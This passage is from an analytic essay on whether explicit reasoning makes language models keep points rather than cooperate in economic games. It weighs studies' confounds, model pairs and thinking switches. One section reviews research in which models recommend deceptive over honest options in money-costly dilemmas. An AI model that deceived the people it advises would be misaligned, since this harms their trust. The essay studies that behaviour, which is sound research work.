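# Confounds in attributing payoff-seeking to explicit reasoning in language models

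## What does it mean to say that reasoning makes a model seek payoff?

Since 2024, several developers have released language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have also put language models into economic games, small decision problems that economists use to study how people weigh their own gain against the good of others. Some report that models that reason first keep more for themselves. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, conclude that reasoning lowers cooperation. They took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than those who took their time. Later experiments with people gave mixed results.

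Payoff-seeking here means choosing the option that gives the chooser more points or money at the expense of a norm such as sharing, cooperating or honesty. The term describes a choice and leaves open whether the model has anything like a motive. Explicit reasoning is the text, called the trace, that a model writes before its answer, either visibly or in a hidden block. To say that reasoning makes a model seek payoff is to make a causal claim that the same model, facing the same decision, would have given more if it had not reasoned. Whether that is true depends on what the researcher counted as giving and what they changed to "add reasoning".

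### The games

The dictator game is the simplest game. One player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give a partner, who has no say. In Li and Shirado's version, the model starts with 100 points and the partner with none. The model loses every point it gives away, and the partner cannot reward or punish it, so a player maximizing its own points gives zero.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Li and Shirado give each player 100 points, which they can either keep or give to their partner, who receives double. If the partner gives, the model ends with 300 points by keeping (its own 100 plus 200 from the partner) and 200 by giving. If the partner keeps, the model ends with 100 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping earns the model 100 more points in either case, so it strictly dominates giving. Yet each player ends with 200 points if both give and only 100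 if both keep. These payoffs match the exchange game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), where two people each hold a cap and prefer the other's, if each values their own cap at 100 and the other's at 200.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of player *i* as

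$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

Here *e* is the sum each player starts with, *c* is a player's contribution to a common pot, α is the factor by which the pot grows, and *N* is the number of players who share it. In Li and Shirado's game, four players start with 100 points each, the pot doubles, and each player contributes either everything or nothing. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back, a quarter of the doubled 200. The rest of the player's payoff depends on what the other three contribute.

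| Others who contribute | Points for contributing | Points for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

If all four players contribute, each ends with 200 points. If nobody does, each ends with 100. A player who keeps their points while the other three contribute ends with 250. Whatever the others do, a player who contributes loses 50 points but gives each of the other three 50, so the group gains 100. The dilemma exists only while α is between 1 and *N*. If α were below 1, the pot would shrink and the group would lose by contributing. If it were above *N*, players would get back more than they put in, so even a purely selfish player would contribute.

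The temptation to keep tokens varies in strength between studies. Piedrahita and colleagues use seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, so when all seven share one pot, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its giver, compared with 0.5 in the four-player game above. Contribution levels from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Researchers usually summarize a model's behavior across these games by its cooperation rate, the share of choices in which it gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others. In the dictator game, they use the average share given away instead. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws on meta-analyses in which people cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute an average of 37.7 per cent of their endowment in public goods games. These rates are near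 the middle of the range for language models, so a model that always cooperates differs from people at least as much as one that never does.

Keeping dominates in a single round, but in repeated play a player who cares only about points may cooperate now to earn more later. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, recounts a 1979 tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had 14 computer strategies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Li and Shirado tell the model that future interaction is uncertain, so it could cooperate in the hope of later gains. Their cooperation rate is therefore best read as a record of who gave up points in that round rather than as a measure of generosity.

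### Four things that go by the name of reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers that govern the computation are the model's weights, and they stay fixed while it writes. Once the model has written a trace, the trace is part of the text from which it computes the answer. With *x* for the prompt, *r* for a trace and *a* for an answer, the probability of an answer is an average over the traces the model might write:

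$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

A model that has just written "keeping pays 50 points more whatever the others do" may well be more likely to write "Option B" next. But if the prompt has already made one answer nearly certain, the trace has little effect on the answer, and *P(a | x, r)* hardly varies with *r*.

Researchers get models to produce reasoning traces in several ways. The oldest is chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step. It changes the prompt and the text that follows, but not the model's weights. Li and Shirado, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o list a set number of reasoning steps before stating a conclusion, and asked again whenever the list was the wrong length.

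Reasoning training changes the model's weights. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, lets it write many attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the kind of writing that led to correct answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and after enough of it the model writes long traces without being told to. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning-trained models, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are their ordinary counterparts. Because the model uses the same weights for everything else, the training could change how it plays a public goods game even when it writes no trace.

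Some reasoning-trained models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, have a thinking switch, which turns the reasoning block on or off without changing the weights. Li and Shirado count both of these models, when switched off, as "non-reasoning models" alongside GPT-4o. That label is a fair description of the output, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unlike GPT-4o, has been through reasoning training even when the switch is off. Their five model families therefore contain two different experiments. Three families (from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) compare separate models, and the other two compare one model with itself.

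Finally, there is the token budget, the amount of reasoning a researcher allows or requests. It can be a cap, like the 6,144 tokens Li and Shirado set for Claude's reasoning block, or a forced length, like their fixed number of steps for GPT-4o. It can also be an effort level, like the low, medium and high settings Piedrahita and colleagues used for OpenAI's o3-mini. A model may stop far below a cap. Unlike the others, a budget is used to compare more reasoning with less, which provides little evidence about how reasoning compares with none.

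Recent results give little reason to think that all four push behaviour in the same direction, so the distinctions between them may matter. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses separate terms in its analysis for thinking variants of models and for chain-of-thought prompting. On average, thinking variants ended up no further from the best collective outcome than other models. Chain-of-thought prompting had no effect, and model size mattered most. By contrast, Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models often free-ride. The newer results don't refute that finding, because the average effect could be near zero even if individual models moved in opposite directions. But they do make it seem unlikely that reasoning lowers cooperation as a general rule.

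### Framing, readout and confounds

Framing cues and the readout also tend to change when reasoning does. Framing cues are words or phrases that indicate to the model what kind of situation it is in, such as "game", "points" or "maximize your reward". The readout is the procedure that turns the model's output into a recorded choice.

Either can become a confound. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) defines a confounding variable as an extraneous variable that differs on average between the levels of the variable under study. In its example, differences in participants' IQ do no harm if the groups have similar averages, but if one group's average is much higher, nobody can tell whether the treatment or IQ caused the difference in outcome. In studies of reasoning in language models, a confound is anything that changes together with reasoning and could produce the observed difference by itself.

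The word "game" in Li and Shirado's prompts does not meet that definition, because it appears both with and without reasoning. It may still influence what the model focuses on in its reasoning, but it cannot create a gap between two conditions that share it. In their reflection condition, however, GPT-4o answers once, and Li and Shirado then ask it to "Consider the outcomes and respond again." The outcomes in this game are points. If the model then switches to keeping, the second look or the mention of outcomes may have caused the switch, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

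The method for reading the models' choices also differed. Li and Shirado required JSON, a structured format with labelled fields, in the chain-of-thought condition and plain text in the others. A program matched replies that contained only "Option A" or "Option B", and GPT-4o extracted the choice from anything longer. Models that reason may write longer replies, and if so, any misreadings by GPT-4o would fall mostly on one side of the comparison. Such errors may not have occurred, or may have been small, but the design doesn't rule them out as a possible cause of the difference.

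Running more trials reduces random error but not the effect of a confound. Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times, which keeps the standard error of a cooperation rate at or below 5 percentage points and that of a difference between two rates at or below about 7. A gap of 20 points is then unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be due to a confound, because every run of a condition used the same wording and readout.

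### Three comparisons

To compare what different studies have measured, let *Y*(*w*, *t*) be the cooperation rate of a model with weights *w* and trace *t*, with the prompt and readout held fixed. Here *w* = 0 for an ordinary model and 1 for a reasoning-trained one, and *t* = 0 if the model writes no trace and 1 if it writes one.

| | No trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | Y(0,0): the model answers directly | Y(0,1): the model reasons because the prompt asks for it |
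| Reasoning-trained weights | Y(1,0): thinking switched off | Y(1,1): thinking switched on |

A prompting study measures Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), the effect of a trace in an ordinary model. Switching thinking on and off measures Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), the effect of a trace in a reasoning-trained model. These effects can differ, partly because prompting produces a short list of steps, while reasoning training produces long working.

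A model pair consists of an ordinary and a reasoning-trained model from one developer, which researchers compare as if only reasoning separated them. That comparison moves from one corner of the table to the opposite corner:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the trace, and the second is the effect of the training on a model that writes no trace. In an invented example, an ordinary model cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and its reasoning-trained counterpart, with a trace, cooperates 30 per cent of the time. Comparing these two rates doesn't show how much of the 60-point drop comes from the trace and how much from the training. If the trained model cooperates 85 per cent of the time with thinking off, the trace accounts for 55 points and the training for 5. If it cooperates only 35 per cent of the time with thinking off, the training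 accounts for 55 points and the trace for 5.

Li and Shirado deal with this by assumption. They "treat reasoning capability as the key differentiator" because the models in a pair came out close together (GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 in December) and presumably share much of their data and design. If "reasoning capability" means the trace, they are assuming that Y(1,0) equals Y(0,0). Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for o1, because the model has no setting that turns its reasoning off. The assumption is also strong, since *w* in a real pair stands for everything the developer changed between two releases. This is a problem for conclusions about reasoning, but not for someone who only wants to know which product to put in charge of a shared budget, since that choice depends on the whole difference between the products.

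The remedy depends on the cause. If the trace produces the selfish choice, a developer can turn the trace off for some decisions, shorten it, or instruct the model to consider the other players as it reasons. If training produces the choice, turning the trace off will do almost nothing, and the developer has to change what the model trains on. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may pick up a competitive habit from tasks that reward outperforming others, which would make training at least part of the cause. If the difference comes from a framing cue or a misread answer, the experiment needs repair, and retraining the model would be wasted effort.

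Reading the traces will not always show which is the case. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), the researchers could read the full traces of one model, GLM 5.3. When it decided who should get preferred tasks, it treated one kind of counterparty noticeably differently, but its traces did not clearly attribute this to who the counterparty was. The researchers recommend studying what models choose under varied conditions alongside what they write. For the same reason, a developer who rewrites a model's traces to sound more cooperative would still have to check whether its choices had changed.

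## What happens when an ordinary model is told to reason first?

The most direct test keeps one model and changes only its prompt, so no difference in training can affect the result. Li and Shirado did this with GPT-4o in their four-player public goods game. When GPT-4o answered straight away, it contributed its points in 96 per cent of trials. When the prompt made it list five or six reasoning steps first, the cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent, which leaves about 38 per cent if the fall is relative and 36 per cent if it is in percentage points. With fifteen steps, the rate was 33 per cent.

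Cooperation fell by 57.7 per cent in the reflection condition, where a second message told GPT-4o to consider the outcomes and answer again. This is presumably a relative fall, because with 100 trials per condition a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. That would leave GPT-4o contributing in about 41 per cent of trials.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, so something in the altered prompts made GPT-4o keep its points. But those prompts differed from the originals in more than one way.

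### What the prompts added besides reasoning

The game prompt sets no goal. It describes the two options and presents everything else as uncertain, including which strategies are preferable. GPT-4o therefore had to supply the content of the steps itself. In a five-step trial that Li and Shirado give as an example, the model clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared the outcomes, and finally accounted for uncertainty and maximized self-interest, which the prompt had not set as a goal.

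The example's last step doesn't undermine the claim that GPT-4o tends to choose its own points as the objective when left to fill in the steps, because that choice is part of the effect. The example is a problem for the claim that reasoning as such favours keeping, because its conclusion depends on that one line. If "self-interest" is replaced with "the group's total", the same arithmetic leads to contributing.

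The reflection message has a different weakness, which is that asking a model to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Since 96 per cent of GPT-4o's first answers were contributions, nearly every switch would be to keeping the points. Suppose the message made GPT-4o switch 60 per cent of the time, whatever it had chosen first. Cooperation would then be 0.96 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.6, or about 41 per cent, which is roughly what happened. Sending the same message to a model that usually keeps its points would test this. DeepSeek-V3, for example, kept them in 77 of 100 trials of the same game. If V3 then mostly contributed, the message would be causing models to switch answers rather than to favour their own payoff.

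Only the step-by-step condition required JSON, but cooperation fell by a similar amount in the reflection condition, where GPT-4o replied in plain text. The JSON format is therefore a less likely explanation, though it could still account for part of the fall in the step-by-step condition.

### Selection by compliance, in people and in models

Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o again whenever it listed the wrong number of steps, so their step-by-step results cover only replies with the right number. The human experiment they were following had a similar but more serious problem.

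In Rand, Greene and Nowak's public goods game, some of the people who had to decide quickly missed the time limit. In 2017 a group of laboratories published a registered replication, a repeat of the experiment with methods and analysis fixed in advance. Hurried people again contributed more when the laboratories excluded participants who had missed the limit, but the difference disappeared when they kept everyone in their randomly assigned group.

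An invented example shows how dropping participants can create a false effect. Half of the participants are decisive and contribute 80 points, and half are hesitant and contribute 40. Random assignment gives the hurried and delayed groups the same mix, and time pressure changes nobody's contribution, so each group averages 60. But the hesitant people in the hurried group miss the time limit, and the researcher drops them. The hurried group now averages 80 and the delayed group still averages 60, a 20-point gap caused entirely by dropping those people.

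Could the same thing explain GPT-4o's fall? Let *q* be the share of replies with the wrong number of steps, and suppose, as the worst case for the finding, that every one of them would have contributed. The cooperation rate over all replies at fifteen steps would then be

$$0.33\,(1-q) + q$$

If *q* were 10 per cent, the figure would be about 40 per cent instead of 33. *q* would have to be about 94 per cent to bring it back up to 96 per cent, but Li and Shirado describe the deviations as occasional. Selection may have shifted their figure a little, but it can't explain the fall from 96 per cent.

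The human evidence is weaker, which limits how much the parallel in Li and Shirado's title can support. A later study they cite, by Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni (2016), reports in its title that extreme time pressure favours self-regarding reactions. GPT-4o's result therefore has to be judged on its own, and one model in one game is limited evidence.

### The same instruction across seven models

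Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, provide a much broader test. They had copies of the same model play each other in repeated games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They tested seven models in four games, for a total of 28 settings, and ran each setting three times at each of nine history lengths, from 0 to 80 visible past rounds. In one arm, the prompt asked the model to think briefly about the rules, the past rounds and its long-term objective, and to state its reasoning before it acted. In the other, the prompt asked only for the action. Both prompts told the model to maximize its total long-run payoff.

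Two of the games are close to Li and Shirado's. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs, and in the public goods game, now with three players, each player again gets back half a point for every point they contribute. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a number from 2 to 5. If the claims are equal, both players get that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim gets that claim plus 2, and the other player gets the lower claim minus 2. In the trust game, players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 20.

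The largest drop in cooperation was in the trust game with 80 visible rounds, where Meta's Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time without a reasoning trace and 6.9 per cent with one. In the traveler's dilemma, cooperation fell by 77.2 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by 64.7 for Google's Gemma-3-12B.

Liu and colleagues got these headline figures by taking, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most. They argue that a plain average would hide the effect, because strong models always cooperate in the easier games, whether or not they reason. That is a fair point, but choosing the worst game for each model biases the figures towards large falls. Gemma's best game would have shown a large rise instead. In the public goods game, it never contributed without a reasoning trace and contributed 53 per cent of the time with one.

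In the full tables for a history of 80 rounds, cooperation is lower with a trace in 17 of the 28 settings, higher in 4 and equal in 7. The average fall across all 28 is about 10 points, compared with 47 across the seven selected games. Excluding the seven ties, to allow for the ceiling, raises the average fall only to 14 points. The three falls just mentioned account for 235 of the 393 points lost across the 17 settings with lower cooperation. Some of the remaining differences may be noise, because there were only three runs and a single early defection can affect all the later rounds of a game. For instance, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in the trust game without a trace averaged 44.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 39.3 points.

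The average also depends heavily on how much of the past the players can see.

| Visible past rounds | Mean cooperation rate without a trace (%) | Mean cooperation rate with a trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| 80 | 60.4 | 50.0 |

The row with no visible rounds is the closest to Li and Shirado's one-shot game, and its results support their finding. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated less with a trace, and average cooperation fell from 97 to 43 per cent. With two visible rounds, the difference nearly disappeared. A model that can see its partner's last moves can reciprocate them, and its reasoning may then take this into account. With 80 visible rounds, the trace lowered cooperation again, though by less than with no visible rounds. Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, cooperation fell by 27 points with a trace and 15 without. This gives some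 support to Liu and colleagues' claim that reasoning amplifies the harm done by a long memory, though the effect is milder than their headline figures suggest.

The no-trace results for three visible rounds look odd. In the public goods game, Gemma never contributed with two or five visible rounds, but contributed 79.2 per cent of the time with three, close to its 71 per cent with a trace. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time with two or five visible rounds but only 60.9 per cent with three, which is closer to its 50.8 per cent with a trace. Runs with the reasoning prompt may have been mixed into the three-round results. None of the comparisons above rely on those results.

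Some of the seven models may also have kept reasoning when the prompt asked for the action alone. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are reasoning-trained models that write a trace by default, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they turned this off or what setting they used. The two models' largest falls at 80 rounds, 17.2 and 5.0 points, are the smallest of the seven, as one would expect if they had reasoned in both arms. But with no visible history, asking for a trace lowered their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 40 and 52 points, so the two arms were not equivalent for them. Excluding both models increases the average fall at 80 rounds from 10.4 points to 12.5.

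### Lower cooperation is not always greater payoff-seeking

In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B players earned 10 points a round without a reasoning trace and 4.66 with one. Each defection may have been an attempt to protect or increase the player's own points, but defecting failed badly as a way to maximize payoff over hundreds of rounds, since cooperation can earn more points in repeated play.

A cooperation rate can also make a small change in behaviour look like a collapse. Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperation in the traveler's dilemma. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 85.2 to 8.0 per cent with a reasoning trace, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The players had probably settled on claiming 4 each, which is still well above the purely competitive outcome, in which both claim 2.

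### Changing what the model reasons about

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the history's content. They kept the reasoning prompt and the 80-round history length the same, but replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent, Llama-4-Scout-17B's from 2.2 to 87.9 and Gemma's from 9.5 to 84.0. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36.3 per cent and Mistral-7B 45.4. Since the models reasoned in both conditions, any effect of the reasoning trace on cooperation depends very strongly on the history the model is shown, at least for the first three.

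Liu and colleagues also counted words in more than 378,000 traces. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, words such as "risk" and "betray" stayed about as frequent, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, by 57 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up about half of the counted terms in settings where cooperation held up, compared with a third where it collapsed. This fits the idea that what a model reasons about affects its choice, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a model shown 80 rounds of cooperation will write "maintain cooperation" partly as a description of that history.

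To test the direction of causation, they trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning. They collected traces from the public goods game, then used keywords and another model's ratings to select 1,843 that were forward-looking, coherent and specific in their use of the history. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on most of these, training only a small set of added weights and leaving the originals frozen. With 80 visible rounds and a trace, cooperation rose in all four games.

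| Game | Original Mistral-7B (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Public goods | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The obvious objection is that the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues didn't select traces by the action taken, but 98 per cent of the selected traces ended in a contribution anyway. They reply that the training carried over to games with other action labels. In their appendix, however, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game use the same label for cooperating, A0, as the public goods game. Only the traveler's dilemma is a real test of this reply, because cooperating there means choosing A3, and A0 is the most competitive claim. Cooperation rose by 79 points in that game, so copying a label can't be the whole explanation. (At some other history lengths,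 between 12 and 25 per cent of the runs in this game still collapsed into defection.)

The fine-tuned model may have a general disposition to cooperate. Because fine-tuning changed the weights, the experiment no longer tests prompting alone, and running the fine-tuned model without a trace would help show how much of the gain depends on what it writes. Still, Mistral-7B kept reasoning before each move and cooperated almost every time, so a written trace does not always lead a model to defect.

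### Asking about the other player

A prompt can also direct the reasoning without any training. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) that GPT-4 did poorly in coordination games, in which players do best by fitting their choices together. In a standard example, two friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they meet repeatedly, they can alternate between the events, but only if each anticipates the other's choice.

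*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a remedy called social chain-of-thought prompting, which uses two prompts in each round. The first has the model predict the other player's next move, and the second has it work out its own best move given that prediction. This reduced GPT-4's failures to respond to even simple strategies, which improved coordination.

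The second prompt asks what is best for the model, which amounts to an instruction to seek payoff. This helps both players in a coordination game because each gains by coordinating with the other. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same two prompts would favour defecting, whatever the model predicted its partner would do. Better coordination is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes a model generous, but it does show that reasoning about its own payoff can improve the joint result when the game allows it. Akata and colleagues also raised cooperation by telling the model that its partner could make mistakes, which gives it a reason not to treat a defection as hostile.

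### When reasoning makes honesty more likely

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct counterexample, using everyday dilemmas in which telling the truth costs money. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option. The study tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, none of which had reasoning training.

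Their design avoids some of the problems in the GPT-4o experiment. In one condition, the model chose straight after the dilemma. In the other, it first deliberated for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length. In both, they measured the choice from the probabilities the model gave to the labels A and B. They also randomized the order of the options.

Without deliberation, the models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time, and less often when it meant giving up more. Deliberation made the honest option more likely across all the model families. The same researchers report the reverse from earlier studies of people, in which time pressure increased honesty. If both findings hold, the human pattern is a poor guide to how a reasoning trace affects a model.

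Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models became more honest because of the arguments in their reasoning. They gave Gemini 3 Flash reasoning traces from the largest Gemma model, cut off before the decision, and asked it to predict the recommendation. It predicted correctly for about 97 per cent of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53 per cent of those that ended in deception, which is no better than guessing. Many traces only listed the pros and cons of both options. Asking a model to reason could also shift it towards honesty before it had written any of its trace, so part of the effect comes from the prompt rather than the reasoning.

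Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive answers are less stable, and that almost any disturbance, including a long reasoning trace, tends to push the model back to honesty. Rewording the dilemma, sampling another trace or adding noise to the model's internal activity all reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Some of that asymmetry would arise even if deceptive answers were not especially unstable. If every dilemma had an 80 per cent chance of an honest answer, a second sample would reverse 20 per cent of the honest answers and 80 per cent of the deceptive ones. In a better test, they took pairs of internal states from just before the model answered, where both states led to the same answer, and moved gradually from one to the other. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answer stayed the same throughout in 192 of 192 honest pairs, but in only 161 of 192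 deceptive ones.

The idea that reasoning returns a model to its most stable answer would fit GPT-4o only if its stable answer in the public goods game were keeping, even though it contributes 96 per cent of the time when it answers at once. That is possible, and one could test it by rewording the game and seeing which choices change. Option order may also explain some of the fall in cooperation. Yuan and colleagues found that models lean towards the option listed last and that reasoning weakens this lean. Li and Shirado always listed contributing first. If GPT-4o favours the first option when it answers immediately, and reasoning weakens that preference too, then some of the fall in cooperation is unrelated to points.

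The honesty result is also limited, because the models were advising someone else, and that person would lose the raise. A model can recommend honesty when another person bears the loss and still keep every point in a game where the points are its own. The dilemmas name a wrong that the user might commit, whereas the public goods game presents two options and a payoff rule, so the models have different things to reason about. The two findings are compatible, and together with the altered histories in the trust game they suggest that an instruction to reason doesn't always shift behavior the same way. Whether it lowers cooperation depends at least partly on what the prompt gives the model to reason about, and a study that compares one reasoning prompt with none can't separate that influence from the effect of reasoning itself.

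## Do reasoning-trained models differ because they reason or because of their training?

GPT-4o and o1 differ in their weights as well as in whether they produce a reasoning trace. Changing the prompt or turning a model's thinking on or off keeps the weights fixed. In their second experiment, Li and Shirado compared different models and also compared thinking on with thinking off in the same model.

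### Five model families in six games

One study tested an ordinary and a reasoning version from each of five model families, running each version 100 times in each of six games, three of which measure cooperation.

| Comparison | What changes | Prisoner's dilemma (% giving) | Public goods (% contributing) | Dictator game (points given out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | Weights and trace | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
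| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | Weights and trace | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Weights and trace | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Switch | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | Probably a switch | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 50.0 → 9.9 |

Cooperation fell in all fifteen comparisons, which is strong evidence that something about the reasoning versions makes them give less. The size of the fall varies widely, partly because DeepSeek-V3 already kept its points in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so its cooperation could hardly fall further. More importantly, switching reasoning on hardly changed Claude's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, while Qwen stopped cooperating altogether. If writing a reasoning trace were enough to make a model keep its points, Claude's cooperation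 should have fallen much more.

Claude did give less in the dictator game, by about 9 points. That is slightly more than the gap of about 8 points between GPT-4o and o1 in the same game, although the drop from GPT-4o to o1 was much larger than Claude's in the other two games. o1 gave nothing in 16 of 100 dictator trials, and its average gift of 42 points and standard deviation of 18.3 match giving exactly half in the other 84. So o1 apparently split the points equally in most dictator games but kept everything in most prisoner's dilemmas. A player who wanted only points would have given nothing in either game. Possibly o1 kept its points in the prisoner's dilemma because it predicted that its partner would do the same, which would have left o1 as the only one giving.

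The three punishment games further complicate this question. In two of them, the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who has treated it or a third person badly. In the third, the ultimatum game, the model names the smallest offer it would accept, and both sides get nothing if the offer is lower. A player who cares only about points in the current round would never give up points to punish and would accept almost any offer.

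All five reasoning versions punished less often than their counterparts on their own behalf. On behalf of a third person, o1, Gemini and Qwen also punished less than their counterparts, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished in all 100 trials, slightly more than their counterparts did. R1 also demanded about 22 points in the ultimatum game, compared with V3's 10. Punishing gives up only 6 points, while contributing puts 100 at stake, so R1 may be willing to give up a few points for a norm but not many. Even so, a general drive to maximize its own points would not produce this pattern.

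The Qwen row may compare two separate versions of the model rather than one model with thinking switched on and off. Li and Shirado describe the two arms as "without and with extended thinking", but they don't name the checkpoint (the saved version of the weights). Alibaba released Qwen3-30B in April 2025 as one model with a thinking switch, then added separate non-thinking and thinking versions in July. Li and Shirado's wording fits the switch better. If they used the July versions, Qwen belongs with the model pairs, and Claude, whose behavior changed least, is the only model in the experiment tested by switching thinking on and off.

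### Three more comparisons, and much larger differences elsewhere

A larger study by Felipe Affonso, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games in 51,906 trials. Its cooperation rate is based on ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. Most lasted ten rounds, and the prompt told the model so. Unlike Li and Shirado, Affonso also randomized the names and order of the options.

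Three of the comparisons are relevant to reasoning. The table's 95 per cent margins of error are calculated from the published standard deviations and trial counts, assuming that trials are independent.

| Comparison | Cooperation rate (%) | Difference (points) | After the partner cooperated (%) | After the partner defected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off → on | 39.8 → 39.3 | −0.5 ± 4.7 | 68.5 → 67.9 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
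| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 28.5 → 26.5 | −2.0 ± 3.5 | 54.0 → 50.1 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 31.0 → 36.6 | +5.6 ± 4.6 | 54.8 → 50.7 | 8.8 → 22.8 |

For Claude Haiku and Gemini, these margins rule out a fall in cooperation of more than about 6 points, whereas Li and Shirado found falls of 64 to 100 points for Qwen. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than V3. The last two columns show that R1 was slightly less likely than V3 to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated, and much more likely to cooperate with one who had just defected. That could be forgiveness, but the same pattern would appear if R1's choices depended less on what its partner had just done.

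Differences between models were far larger than any of these. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that range comes from the design, because Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play both each other and fixed strategies, but had nine frontier models play only the fixed strategies. Among the 16 models that faced the same opponents, cooperation still ranged from 1.5 to 56.8 per cent.

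Affonso concludes that developer predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning or generation does, but the data support a weaker claim. Developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in the 25 models' average rates, but sorting the models into seven groups at random would account for about 25 per cent on average. Anthropic's frontier models cluster between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, while OpenAI's models and Google's are each spread over about 50 percentage points.

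These spreads also test Li and Shirado's assumption that models released close together are similar enough for reasoning to be the main difference between them. OpenAI released two non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, on the same day. Against the same opponents, Mini cooperated 38.5 per cent of the time and Nano 15.1. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differ by 25 points, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro by 20, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by only one. The parallel is imperfect because Mini and Nano differ in size, and o1 and GPT-4o may not. Still, two OpenAI or Google models can differ by 20 points or more because of something other than reasoning, so a gap of that size between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one need not come from the reasoning trace. The gaps of 76 to 98 points for OpenAI and Google in Li and Shirado's two all-or-nothing games are harder to explain this way.

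The assumption holds best for DeepSeek, which built V3 and R1 from the same pretrained base. Even there, the two models were trained differently after that. DeepSeek also used answers from an R1-type model to train V3, so V3 is not a clean example of a model without reasoning training.

### Were the other models really not thinking?

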